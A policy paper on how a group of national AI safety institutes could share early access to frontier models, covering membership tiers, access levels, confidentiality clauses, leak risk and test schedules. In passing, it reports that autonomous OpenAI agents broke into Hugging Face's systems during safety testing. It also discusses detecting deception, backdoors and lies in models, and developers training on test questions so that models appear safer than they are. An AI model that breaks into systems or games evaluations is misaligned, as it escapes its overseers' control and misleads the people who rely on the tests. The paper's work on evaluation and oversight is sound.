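Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested three tiers for the Network. Core members would be countries with an established institute and strong cybersecurity. They would vote, lead working groups and have full access to shared resources. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is newer, would join working groups and see some of the resources but could not vote. Observers, which could include other governments, international organisations, universities and companies, would give expert advice on particular projects.

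The proposal resembles a core and universal college with an outer ring of advisers. However, its tiers were meant for a network that shares methods, and the same paper advised against sharing unreleased models through that network. The information might be too sensitive even for some core members, and the Network could not make anyone comply. Developers and the British and American institutes would probably also prefer to keep their own arrangements, and developers might sign fewer voluntary agreements if they knew the results would be shared more widely.

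These objections still hold, but they apply mainly to giving a whole tier access at once, and less to letting one well-protected institute run one kind of test. A college could therefore use tiers to decide who votes on the testing plan, and decide each member's access to the model separately.

Requiring members to have an institute is a weakness of the proposal, because some of the most exposed countries have none and would start as observers. A regional institute could let several such countries share a seat. *Safer together* cites the EU's place in the Network as a model.

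### Whether to include China

China trains frontier models but does not belong to the Network. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested associate membership as one option, which would allow China to cooperate on safety without committing core members to work with it on everything. Britain had done something similar at Bletchley by inviting Chinese officials to only some of the meetings. But American officials worry about Chinese misuse of AI, and members might stop discussing sensitive results if Chinese officials were present.

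Alternatively, individual Chinese researchers or bodies could become observers. The paper's candidates include the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which runs its own evaluation platform. Such experts could improve the tests, but academics cannot commit their government to anything or make a Chinese developer hand over a release candidate. The academy is also part of a ministry, so admitting it would involve the Chinese government fairly directly.

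An older and more ambitious proposal would give China a material reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an international agency that would grow out of the Network and check countries' rules for frontier AI. Only countries with approved rules could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thought that building such institutions might take decades and that the idea would become less effective if developers needed less computing power. The United States would also have to let an international agency influence export controls it uses for its own security.

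Qiao and colleagues propose smaller steps, beginning with an exchange of methods and joint evaluations and moving gradually towards mutual recognition of results. Mutual recognition would be difficult because American and Chinese institutes would each be accepting results that they could not fully check. But excluding China might lead to two separate groups, neither of which accepts the other's results. China now has another forum through which it could organise tests, since 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization.

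On balance, a college for American models should not give Chinese institutes access to release candidates or detailed cyber results, because a rival could use both. Exchanging methods for testing loss of control is safer, and so is agreeing on whom to call after an accident. For a Chinese model, the roles would be reversed. If a Chinese developer offered foreign institutes a release candidate, those institutes could form a separate group for that model without deciding China's place in the main one.

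### How much of the model each member may use

Institutes can share anything from a one-page summary to the model itself. Deeper access generally lets testers learn more but would make a leak more damaging. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefits and risks of most of the kinds of model access in this table.

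| Access | What a tester can learn | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of results | Which dangerous tasks the model can do, and how sure the first testers are | Which areas the model is strong in, before the developer has announced it |
| Full results | How the tests worked and what they left out | Working attacks, hazardous biology, the test questions |
| Queries to the release candidate | Whether the results hold in the tester's own languages and on its own kinds of system | Training data, or enough answers to help copy the model |
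| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | Direct help for a dishonest tester or anyone who steals a tester's login |
| Visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem | Whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal | Dangerous details missing from the final answer, and text that a competitor could train on |
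| Fine-tuning, or further training on the tester's own data | Abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out | Data and methods for removing safeguards |
| Weights | Signs of deception or hidden abilities in the model's internal calculations | The whole model, permanently |

The order is only a rough guide to risk. Full results may contain dangerous details, while queries to a well-guarded release candidate may produce little that the public could not get after launch. A convener might therefore reasonably let a member query the model but not read the full results. But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even ordinary query access can be enough to extract training data or transfer a model's abilities to another model.

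Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. The first includes queries, visible reasoning and a version without safeguards, and they consider it the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice. The second adds fine-tuning and the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. They think developers could offer this today, although the probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. The third gives access to the model's internal calculations. When they wrote, in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried that on a closed model.

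Not every institute needs the deepest access. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and view of a model's internals. In a fairness audit of 1,650 small models, extra queries and computing power helped more than seeing the internals. When the task was to spot a developer passing off the response to one input as the response to another, access to the internals was decisive. In a third task, detecting lies by four large language models, most of the benefit came from seeing one internal layer, and deeper access added little.

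They conclude that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. Charnock and colleagues disagree, at least for problems such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), which are very hard to find from outside. Both may be right, since the experiments did not cover backdoors or dangerous capabilities such as hacking. A host institute that wants to know whether a model could break into its country's power grid should probably ask for more queries and a version of the model without safeguards. The lead institute has more reason to ask for access to the model's internals, because it may have to judge whether the model is hiding something.

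Testers can study the model's internals without taking a copy of the weights, by sending instructions to the developer's servers or working on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing evaluators inside the company, in person or with remote access like an employee's. Another option is a "clean room", which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as an isolated physical or digital space for analysing sensitive information. Technical methods can also keep the developer's and testers' secrets from each other. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a test of a proprietary frontier-class model in which the developer kept its weights private and the testers kept their questions private. Legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle to such tests than computing power.

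*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still finds a gap between the secure systems that are possible and those in use. Working at a developer's offices does not guarantee deep access either. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Before its testers arrive, a college should write down what they may do on site.

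### Scoring five countries

Suppose five countries want to join a college for a new model. Avaria is a large ally with a strong institute. Belmora is a small financial centre with excellent testers. Corvia has a large population, and its hospitals and power companies depend on the model, but its institute is only a year old. Delmark is average in most respects. Estoria has few users, badly defended networks and no institute.

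The convener scores each country from 0 to 10 on the four criteria. Importance and exposure measure its need, while skill and security measure its readiness. The convener initially weights importance and exposure at 20% each, and skill and security at 30% each. A country with a weighted score of at least 6.5 joins the core, one with at least 4 becomes an associate, and the rest are observers.

| Country | Importance | Exposure | Skill | Security | Score with need at 40% | Score with need at 60% |
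|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaria | 8 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8.4 (core) | 8.1 (core) |
| Belmora | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7.4 (core) | 6.6 (core) |
| Corvia | 9 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 6.0 (associate) | 7.0 (core) |
| Delmark | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.8 (associate) | 5.7 (associate) |
| Estoria | 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2.9 (observer) | 3.6 (observer) |

Corvia's first score is 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.0, which makes it an associate. If the convener raises the weight of need to 60%, Corvia's score rises to 7.0 and it joins the core, but no other country changes tier.

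The result depends on the weights. If *w* is the weight of need, Corvia's score is 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*), which reaches 6.5 when need has half the weight. Belmora's is 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*), which falls below 6.5 once need has more than 62.5%. A convener who saw the scores first could choose weights to include Corvia, Belmora or both, so the college should publish the weights before anyone scores a country. Corvia could also qualify by training its testers, since two more points for skill would raise its original score from 6.0 to 6.6.

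Access to the model should depend on minimum levels of skill and security instead of the total score. In a single total, Corvia's great need would make up for its weak security, but need does not prevent leaks. The convener might set these minimums:

| Access | Minimum skill | Minimum security | Countries that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of results, edited for safety | None | None | All five |
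| Queries to the release candidate | 3 | 5 | Avaria, Belmora, Corvia, Delmark |
| Full results | 3 | 6 | Avaria, Belmora, Delmark |
| Version without safeguards, with visible reasoning | 6 | 8 | Avaria, Belmora |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 9 | Avaria, Belmora |
| A copy of the weights | – | – | None |

Corvia's access stays the same when it joins the core, but it gains a vote on which tests to run. It could ask for tests on the software that its power companies use. Avaria could then run them on the version without safeguards, or let Corvia's testers do so in a clean room in Avaria. Delmark is only an associate, but it may read full results that Corvia may not. Corvia might resent this, but it would have to improve its security to read them too.

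### Giving reasons for a refusal

If the convener refuses Corvia's request for the full results, Corvia should have a right to know why. Bank supervisors already expect a home supervisor to explain an exclusion when a host asks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes a related case about export controls, arguing that governments should negotiate for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exceptions for allies and some form of remedy.

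A country that knows why it was refused can fix the problem. If Corvia learns that it missed the security requirement by one point, it can pay for separate test computers and apply again. Without a reason, it might spend the money on more testers, which would not help. Giving reasons also makes it harder for a convener to apply the criteria selectively, because other members can compare how it treated similar countries. Finally, reasons show a refused institute who made the decision, so it knows whom it has to persuade. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, it was publicly unclear who had made the decision.

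A short letter within, say, ten working days would be enough. It should include the criterion the country failed, the access it cannot have, who decided, and when it can apply again. If the developer or the home government overruled the convener, the letter should include that too.

The main objection is that some reasons are secret. The home authority may know from intelligence that a foreign service has broken into Corvia's institute, and saying so could reveal how it found out. The letter could then give "security" as the reason and leave out the evidence. Corvia would still know that hiring more testers would not help. A home government could abuse this exception by calling every refusal a security matter, so the secretariat should publish how many refusals each home authority attributes to security.

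Under a right to reasons, a convener could still refuse Corvia access to the model, even for a bad reason, but it would have to put that reason in writing. The other members could then decide whether to keep working under those terms.

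## Writing the confidentiality terms

Before Avaria's institute gives Corvia test results, both countries and the developer need to know what Corvia may do with them. A written agreement can set out who may share what, and what happens when a court or a minister demands to see the results, though it can't guarantee secrecy.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

Different information needs protection from different people, and for different lengths of time.

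| Information | Who should not get it | Harm if they do | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as a model's design or training methods | Competitors and rival states | They catch up more cheaply | Months or years |
| Launch dates | Competitors and share traders | Rivals time their own launches, and traders profit | Until the launch |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Anyone who wants to misuse the model | They get past its refusals and filters | Until the developer fixes them, or indefinitely for published weights |
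| Hazardous findings, such as a working attack or a step in making a toxin | Criminals, hostile states and sometimes a friendly state's intelligence agencies | Attacks on people outside the arrangement | Often long after the developer has fixed the model |
| An institute's secret test questions | The developer | It can train the model on them | As long as the institute reuses them |

Confidentiality terms need to protect an institute's test questions from the developer, as well as prevent the leaks by institutes that developers usually worry about. Suppose an institute has 200 secret questions about making a toxin. Training the developer's next model on the correct answers would make it look more capable than it is, while training it to refuse those 200 questions would make it look safer than it is, because it may still answer similar ones. This could happen without bad faith, for example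 if test transcripts end up in the data the developer uses to improve its filters.

An institute that queries a model on the developer's servers normally leaves every question in the developer's logs. The agreement must therefore limit who may read those logs and ban training on them. The institute can also check for such training by writing two equally hard sets of questions, using only one on the current model, and testing the next model on both. If the next model scores 80% on the used set and 55% on the fresh one, the institute should suspect that the used questions got into the training data.

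### How a banking MoU protects information

Bank supervisors usually protect shared information through memoranda of understanding (MoUs), which the Basel Committee describes as a "promise of intent". The main protections are in the Committee's guidance on inspections abroad. Before a home supervisor inspects a bank's foreign operation, the host supervisor can ask it to promise to use what it learns only for specific supervisory purposes. The home supervisor also promises, as far as its law allows, not to pass the information to third parties without the host's consent. The host identifies the information it normally restricts, such as details of individual customers, and the home supervisor identifies any exceptions it needs.

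Institutes could copy this procedure almost unchanged. A developer could list what it normally keeps from testers, such as training data, and each institute could say where it needs an exception and why.

A supervisor that breaks an MoU mainly risks getting less information in future. That risk deters an institute that expects to test the next model, but has little effect on one that expects to lose its access anyway. A developer that wants more protection can ask each institute to sign a contract as well.

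### Three tests for a partner

The Basel Committee expects a partner to meet three criteria before supervisors agree to share confidential information: materiality, equivalence and reliability.

In banking, materiality means that two countries have enough cross-border business to justify sharing information. For AI, a college can instead consider how important the model is in a country and how exposed the country is to misuse. It should apply this criterion to each item of information as well as to each member. Corvia, whose power companies depend on the model, has a good reason to see results on attacks against power systems, but much less reason to learn the developer's launch date more than a few weeks ahead.

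Equivalence means that the recipient's law protects information as well as the sender's law does. Whether it does can depend on where a country has put its institute. AISI is part of the British government, Japan's institute is in a public agency and Singapore's is in a university, so different rules on secrecy and public records may apply to each. Lawyers should compare at least the penalties for staff who leak, the exemptions from freedom-of-information law, and the powers of courts and parliaments to demand documents. If Corvia's law is weaker, its institute could read the results in Avaria without taking any material home.

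Reliability is whether the partner can protect information in practice, judged by its judicial and political credibility and its record as a regulator. Most institutes are too young to have much of a record, so a college could instead ask how each one handled earlier releases, whether its testers can leave to join a competing developer, and who in government can order it to hand over its files.

Home authorities need to pass this test too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also from the Associated Press, adds that CAISI had no permanent leader. A foreign institute sending CAISI secret test questions could not be sure who would read them, though neither fact suggests that CAISI leaks. The Brennan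 Center, an American legal think tank, describes CISA, which helped set up the classified testing process, as "in tatters" after it lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

### Originator control

The promise not to pass information on without its source's consent is a form of originator control, a rule that intelligence services also rely on. The rule lets a source share information with one partner without having to trust everyone that partner trusts.

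The rule is harder to apply to test results because they often have several sources. Suppose Avaria's institute finds that a model can break into control software used by Corvia's power companies. The full report contains Avaria's test method, Corvia's description of its power grid, and the model's answers, which the developer regards as confidential. Under strict originator control, Avaria cannot give the description of the grid to its own intelligence service, which is the protection Corvia needs. But Corvia cannot show the report to its power companies until both Avaria and the developer agree.

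Strict originator control would also let a developer suppress unfavorable findings. It could refuse to let the institute share a finding that its safeguards fail, on the ground that the transcript shows how they work. The agreement should therefore separate the developer's secrets from the institute's conclusions. The developer could remove a description of its filter from the report but could not stop Avaria from telling the other members that the filter failed.

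Two further rules would reduce delays. The source should have to answer a request for consent by a deadline, and an institute that finds a serious danger should be able to warn the country at risk without asking anyone, as long as the warning is short and leaves out the method.

The agreement also has to define "third party". If the term means only people outside a member's government, CAISI could give a foreign institute's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA) without breaking its promise. Each member should name the agencies that may read what it receives.

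### When the law overrides a promise

The Basel Committee limits its version of originator control to what the law allows. In its example, a home supervisor that discovers a serious crime under its own law during an inspection abroad may have to report it to the police at once. In that case, the home supervisor should tell the host supervisor what it intends to do. An institute could face the same conflict, but freedom-of-information requests, court cases, parliamentary inquiries and classification are more likely to cause problems.

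Freedom-of-information laws let the public request government documents, and an MoU cannot exempt a document from them. Britain's Freedom of Information Act protects information whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence, which should cover most of a developer's trade secrets. Its exemption for confidential information from foreign governments is weaker, because officials must weigh it against the public interest, and a commissioner and then a tribunal can overrule them. The American act exempts classified information, trade secrets, confidential commercial information and reports on the examination of banks. None of its nine exemptions is specifically for AI evaluations, so an unclassified report from a foreign institute would have less certain protection than a bank examiner's report.

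A recent American case suggests that governments can still withhold a great deal. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the unpublished American testing framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By 15 September the government had released 132 pages, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes as revealing the framework only "very partly". The Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This offers a foreign institute some reassurance, but another government might not fight as hard to protect a foreign institute's report.

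Courts can override originator control even for intelligence. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American intelligence agencies had told Britain about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The government had argued that publication would breach the originator's control over the information and damage intelligence sharing. The court gave weight to that principle, but an American judge had already made similar findings in public. Parliament later restricted such disclosures and allowed closed hearings for sensitive evidence. An institute could face a similar order if, for example, victims of a cyberattack sued a developer and requested the test results.

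Legislators can also demand documents, and they have good reason to, because a secret testing programme may be failing without anyone outside knowing. The US Senate's inquiry into the bank BCCI exposed dealings between supervisors that they had treated as confidential. An agreement should not forbid members to speak to their own parliaments. It could instead ask them to request a closed session for safeguard weaknesses and hazardous findings, and to tell whoever supplied the information before they disclose it.

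Classification protects a document well against public requests, but it can keep the document from the partner who helped write it. The classified tests under Executive Order 14409 already raise this risk. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) notes that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If AISI contributed a test and an American agency classified the results, AISI might be unable to read them. Before a joint test, members should agree on what each government may classify, and each should keep the right to use its own contribution.

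### Secrecy terms already in force

Article 78 of the EU AI Act already requires the Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets (including source code), security interests and classified information. They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article does not stop them from passing on warnings or giving evidence under criminal law.

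The same article allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. The AI Office could therefore join a college, but lawyers would have to decide whether "regulatory authorities" covers AISI and CAISI, which are not regulators. Under the EU's law on public access to documents, the Commission needs the originator's consent to release documents it receives from abroad that are classified as confidential or higher, but unclassified documents have no such guarantee.

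The AI Office's role as an enforcer is harder to deal with. A developer may hesitate to let AISI share a safeguard weakness with an office that can fine it. The AI Office may be unable to reassure the developer by promising to use the information only for testing, because it may not be allowed to ignore evidence that a company has broken the law. It could at least promise to tell the source before acting, as a bank supervisor does when it finds a crime.

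Governments have said little about the secrecy terms in their agreements with developers. Executive Order 14409 mentions confidentiality, security and intellectual property but gives no details. In May, a spokesperson said that CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI reflected "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department removed a section about the newer agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A foreign institute cannot tell from such statements whether CAISI may share anything with it. A college should publish its standard terms, which would reveal nothing about any model.

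### What to share with the whole Network

The most detailed proposal for deciding what to share, Thurnherr (2025), came before most of these disputes. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* covers what the British and American institutes should give the other members of the Network, and lists three benefits of sharing. Common standards would spare developers from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness would build trust in the UK and the US, which have the best access to information. Sharing would also help other institutes contribute to research instead of repeating work.

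The main risks of sharing information are a loss of developers' trust and leaks that help rivals or criminals. Developers that give information voluntarily could stop if an institute shared too much. Even safety research can be dangerous to share, since a method for revealing a model's harmful abilities can also help someone use them. Thurnherr mentions some smaller drawbacks that the framework leaves out. Sharing takes staff time, institutes that all copy the same methods may miss the same problems, and a strategy is harder to change once others have adopted it.

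For information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks two questions:

1. Does it include potentially sensitive or proprietary information?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research on AI capabilities or increase national security risks?

If both answers are no, the institute should share. If either is yes, it should not share with the Network for now, though it might share with a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it should decide case by case according to domestic priorities.

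| Verdict | Information | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default ("no brainers") | Lessons about running an institute, and research plans; evaluation standards; risk management standards; evaluation software such as Inspect; definitions of AI incidents | Low risk; helps others build skills and agree on terms |
| Decide case by case ("gray area") | Preliminary research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results of tests before deployment, shared afterwards; results of tests after deployment | Useful, but could help someone misuse a model or damage relations with its developer |
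| Withhold from the Network for now ("high trust") | Reports of cyber incidents at developers; results of tests before deployment, shared before deployment; access to unreleased models; weights, private datasets and other proprietary information | A leak could help thieves, competitors or rival states, and developers might stop cooperating |

Whether information is safe to share can depend on its level of detail. A thief might learn how to steal a model from a full report on a break-in at a developer, but a less detailed version might be safe. A forecast that a future model will help with a particular kind of attack could give criminals a reason to try to steal it. Thurnherr accepts that the categories are too broad and will need regular revision. The balance would also change if the two institutes gained legal powers to demand information, because they would depend less on developers' goodwill.

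Thurnherr's verdicts are sensible for a network of nine countries and the EU, whose members have very different security and no shared confidentiality agreement. But the information in the bottom row includes most of what a college for early access would be set up to share. The paper does allow bilateral sharing with specific trusted allies, and a small college would be a modest extension of that.

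A bigger weakness is that the two questions measure only the risk of sharing. The test is based on the assumption that sharing would help, but it doesn't measure how much. If a release candidate can break into Corvia's power grid, that result is both proprietary and dangerous, so under the test the institute would withhold it from the Network, even though Corvia urgently needs to know. A college should add a third question: who could be harmed if the institute keeps quiet? If the risk is high either way, the institute would have reason to warn Corvia without revealing the attack method.

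### Two findings held within one government

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Journal linked the decision to concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies.

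On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser with concerns about the reported order, citing the Journal as his source for it. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and praised its public work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In November, ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. The halt was not complete, since NIST published CAISI's call for comments on evaluation methods later that month.

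A detailed report on a model's cyber skills can guide attackers, so there were reasons for caution. But foreign institutes that relied on CAISI's reports stopped receiving them, and no one had broken a promise. Ordinary confidentiality terms restrict what members may disclose but don't oblige them to share anything. A college therefore needs to guarantee every member a minimum, such as an edited summary of each test.

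In the other case, Anthropic and OpenAI were each running the kind of test that early access is for, on unreleased models, when their researchers discovered flaws in cryptography that much of the internet relies on. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the companies had promptly told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement describes no disclosure to other governments, though the same cryptography protects their banks and hospitals.

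According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), three American agencies had already issued a statement on 2 December saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but they did not name the companies or the affected systems. The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It also told them to remove several older methods, without saying that anyone had broken them.

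Outsiders soon began to guess what had been found, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) lists some of the clues. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the weaknesses affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which secure most web traffic. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier relayed a claim from a "reliable source" that one such curve was broken. The government had not confirmed any of this. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

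Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed, expensive upgrade that breaks important systems. Keeping the attack methods secret was reasonable because criminals could have used them. Withholding the names of the affected systems is harder to justify once the guidance has given strong hints, because a capable attacker can follow those hints while defenders have to plan based on rumours.

*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the NSA was considering restrictions on AI cryptography research that could require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their work in the meantime. Foreign nationals generally cannot hold American clearances, so similar rules for model testing would exclude most foreign testers. A confidentiality agreement could not change that, but it could require the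 home authority to say that its rules were the reason for the exclusion.

### How likely is a leak?

If each member has the same independent chance of a leak at each launch, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × L)

where *p* is the chance per member per launch, *n* is the number of members and *L* is the number of launches. Suppose *p* is 1% and the group tests six models in a year. Three members have 18 chances to leak, so P = 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17%. Ten members have 60 chances, and P rises to about 45%. To bring ten members back to 17%, each would have to cut its own chance to about 0.3%.

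The 1% is only an illustration, and the risks may not be independent, because members may share a weakness. If all ten read results on one website and the only risk is a 1% chance per launch that someone breaks into it, the chance of a leak over six launches is about 6%, however many members there are. But one break-in would expose what all ten could see. The expected number of member leaks is 0.6 (60 × 1%) whether the risks are independent or shared, but independent leaks would usually come one at a time, while a shared website would produce fewer, larger ones.

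The risk also varies by member and by secret. A careless member with a 5% chance of leaking per launch has a 26% chance of leaking over six launches, which is higher than the combined chance for three average members. A spectacular result is more likely to leak than a dull one. Outsiders can also draw conclusions without a leak, which the formula leaves out. In the cryptography case, they started doing so within two days of the official statements, partly from public guidance.

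A larger group may also make each member less careful, because it is harder to trace a leak to one of ten institutes than to one of three. An intruder who gets into one institute may stay there for several launches. But members may tighten their security after a first leak, making later leaks less likely.

These figures support limiting detail more than limiting membership. If three of the college's ten members receive full results and the other seven receive only an edited summary, the chance that the full results leak stays at about 17%. The summary is more likely to leak, but that would do much less harm. Short expiry dates also help, because a leaked launch date does no damage after the launch.

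### Model clauses

The clauses below would need legal review before anyone signed them. The United States would probably object most to clauses 5 and 8, which limit its control over dangerous findings. But without them, a foreign institute could comply fully with the agreement and still learn nothing about a danger to its own country.

1. Each member will use what it receives only to test the model, reduce the risks it finds and warn people in danger.
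2. The source will label each item as a trade secret, launch information, a safeguard weakness, a hazardous finding or a test question. It will also give a date when the label expires or comes up for review.
3. A member may share an item only with the people and agencies it has listed in advance. Anyone else, including another agency of the same government, needs the source's written consent. If an item has several sources, all must agree. A source will answer within five working days and give reasons for a refusal.
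4. The developer may remove its trade secrets from a report. It may not change the members' conclusions or keep them from other members.
5. A member that finds a serious danger to another country will warn that country within 24 hours. The warning will describe the danger and how to reduce it, but leave out the method. The member needs nobody's consent to send it.
6. Every member will receive an edited summary of each test.
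7. The developer will not train models or filters on the members' test questions or on transcripts that contain them. It will name the staff who can read the logs and delete the logs after 90 days.
8. Before a joint test, each member will say which results its government may classify. Every member may continue to use the material that it supplied.
9. If the law requires a member to disclose an item or act on it, the member will tell the source first where the law allows. It will claim any exemption that properly applies and disclose no more than it must.
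10. Each member will store items on approved computers, record who opens them and delete them when it no longer needs them.
11. A member that suspects a leak will tell the source within 24 hours. The group may suspend that member's access to similar items for up to 30 days while it investigates.
12. These clauses are not legally binding between governments. A developer and a member may turn any of them into a contract. A member that leaves will continue to protect what it has received.

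## Scheduling the tests and combining the results

Even with willing members and signed confidentiality terms, a college has to fit its tests into the time before launch. Developers rarely allow more than a few weeks, so the members need to agree on who tests what, and when, before they get access to the model.

### How long testers have had

Developers disclose some testing periods in system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects them. For Claude Opus 4.5, launched by Anthropic in November 2025, AISI had eight days and CAISI had a week. For Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, CAISI again had a week, but AISI had only three working days. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken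 too long to develop.

OpenAI has sometimes allowed longer access, with the longest continuous period for an outside tester lasting between two and three weeks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). More recently, some testers complained of getting days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they reach its usage limit before they can run a large test.

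The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI recommends more time. An appendix to its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), says that evaluation teams should have time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". The figure is an example, not a fixed minimum, so a developer can defend a shorter period for a simple or familiar test. The same appendix entitles independent external evaluators to adequate time. A developer can do without them if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no one qualified.

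An institute benefits from these terms only if the developer chooses it as an evaluator. A college can still use the 20 days as a starting point for negotiation. Its members can save some of that time by designing and debugging their tests on a public model beforehand, but even then three working days would be very little time.

### Four schedules for fifteen days

Suppose five institutes each need ten working days with a release candidate, 50 in total, and the developer allows 15. That is three weeks, which matches the longest period the Future of Life Institute found at OpenAI.

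| Schedule | When the last institute finishes | What happens within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | Day 50 | The first finishes, the second gets halfway and three never start |
| All at once | Day 10, if the developer can serve five teams | All five finish, with five days to spare |
| Home authority first, then the others together | Day 20 | The home institute finishes and the other four get five days each |
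| Divided by risk area, all at once | Day 10 | Each area gets ten days from one institute, with five days to spare |

When institutes test in turn, each can build on the previous one's results and has the developer's servers to itself. But fifty working days is ten weeks, and few developers would delay a launch that long. If the institutes split the fifteen days equally, each gets three, as AISI did with Opus 4.6.

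Testing all at once is the fastest way to let every institute run its full programme, but it puts the most strain on the developer. If the developer can serve *c* teams at full speed, the tests take 50 ÷ *c* days, with a minimum of ten days. With capacity for two teams, they take 25 days. All five teams can finish within the fifteen days only if the developer has capacity for at least 3.3. These estimates overstate the problem somewhat, because testers spend part of their time reading results, but a college should still negotiate for query capacity as well as days.

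Simultaneous tests also duplicate a lot of work and can be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, according to Axios. If five teams run hacking tests at once, five practice networks have to contain the model.

Putting the home authority first takes time from everyone else. If its institute uses ten days, the other four have half the time they need. They could start on day 6 and finish on day 15, but then nobody would have time to check a fix. A short head start is easier to justify, and two days should be enough for the home institute to check that access works and look for results that need tighter handling. If the home government wants a full review first, as the White House did in September 2026, it should ask the developer for the model earlier so that the other institutes don't lose time.

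The college could split the tests into five areas: cyber, biology and chemistry, loss of control, safeguards, and misuse in languages other than English. An institute that tested all five alone would have two days for each. If it takes only one, it can spend all ten days there and try much harder tests, but it will have no results of its own for the other four. If the cyber team misses something, no other team will be testing for it, and if that team's government prefers to keep a result quiet, the other members may never know.

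Combining these schedules would probably work best. Each institute could spend six days leading on one area and four days checking another institute's area, so that every area gets two teams. The home institute would start on day 1 and the others on day 3. All would finish by day 12, leaving three days to compare results and test fixes. Where two governments distrust each other, neither one's institute should be the only one checking the other's work.

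### The joint tests so far

The British and American institutes ran two joint tests of unreleased models in late 2024. The first was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a limited period of access, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a long technical report on the methods. The institutes covered biology, cyber, software and safeguards. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), they worked in parallel on "separate but complementary tests". They released only the American results for biology.

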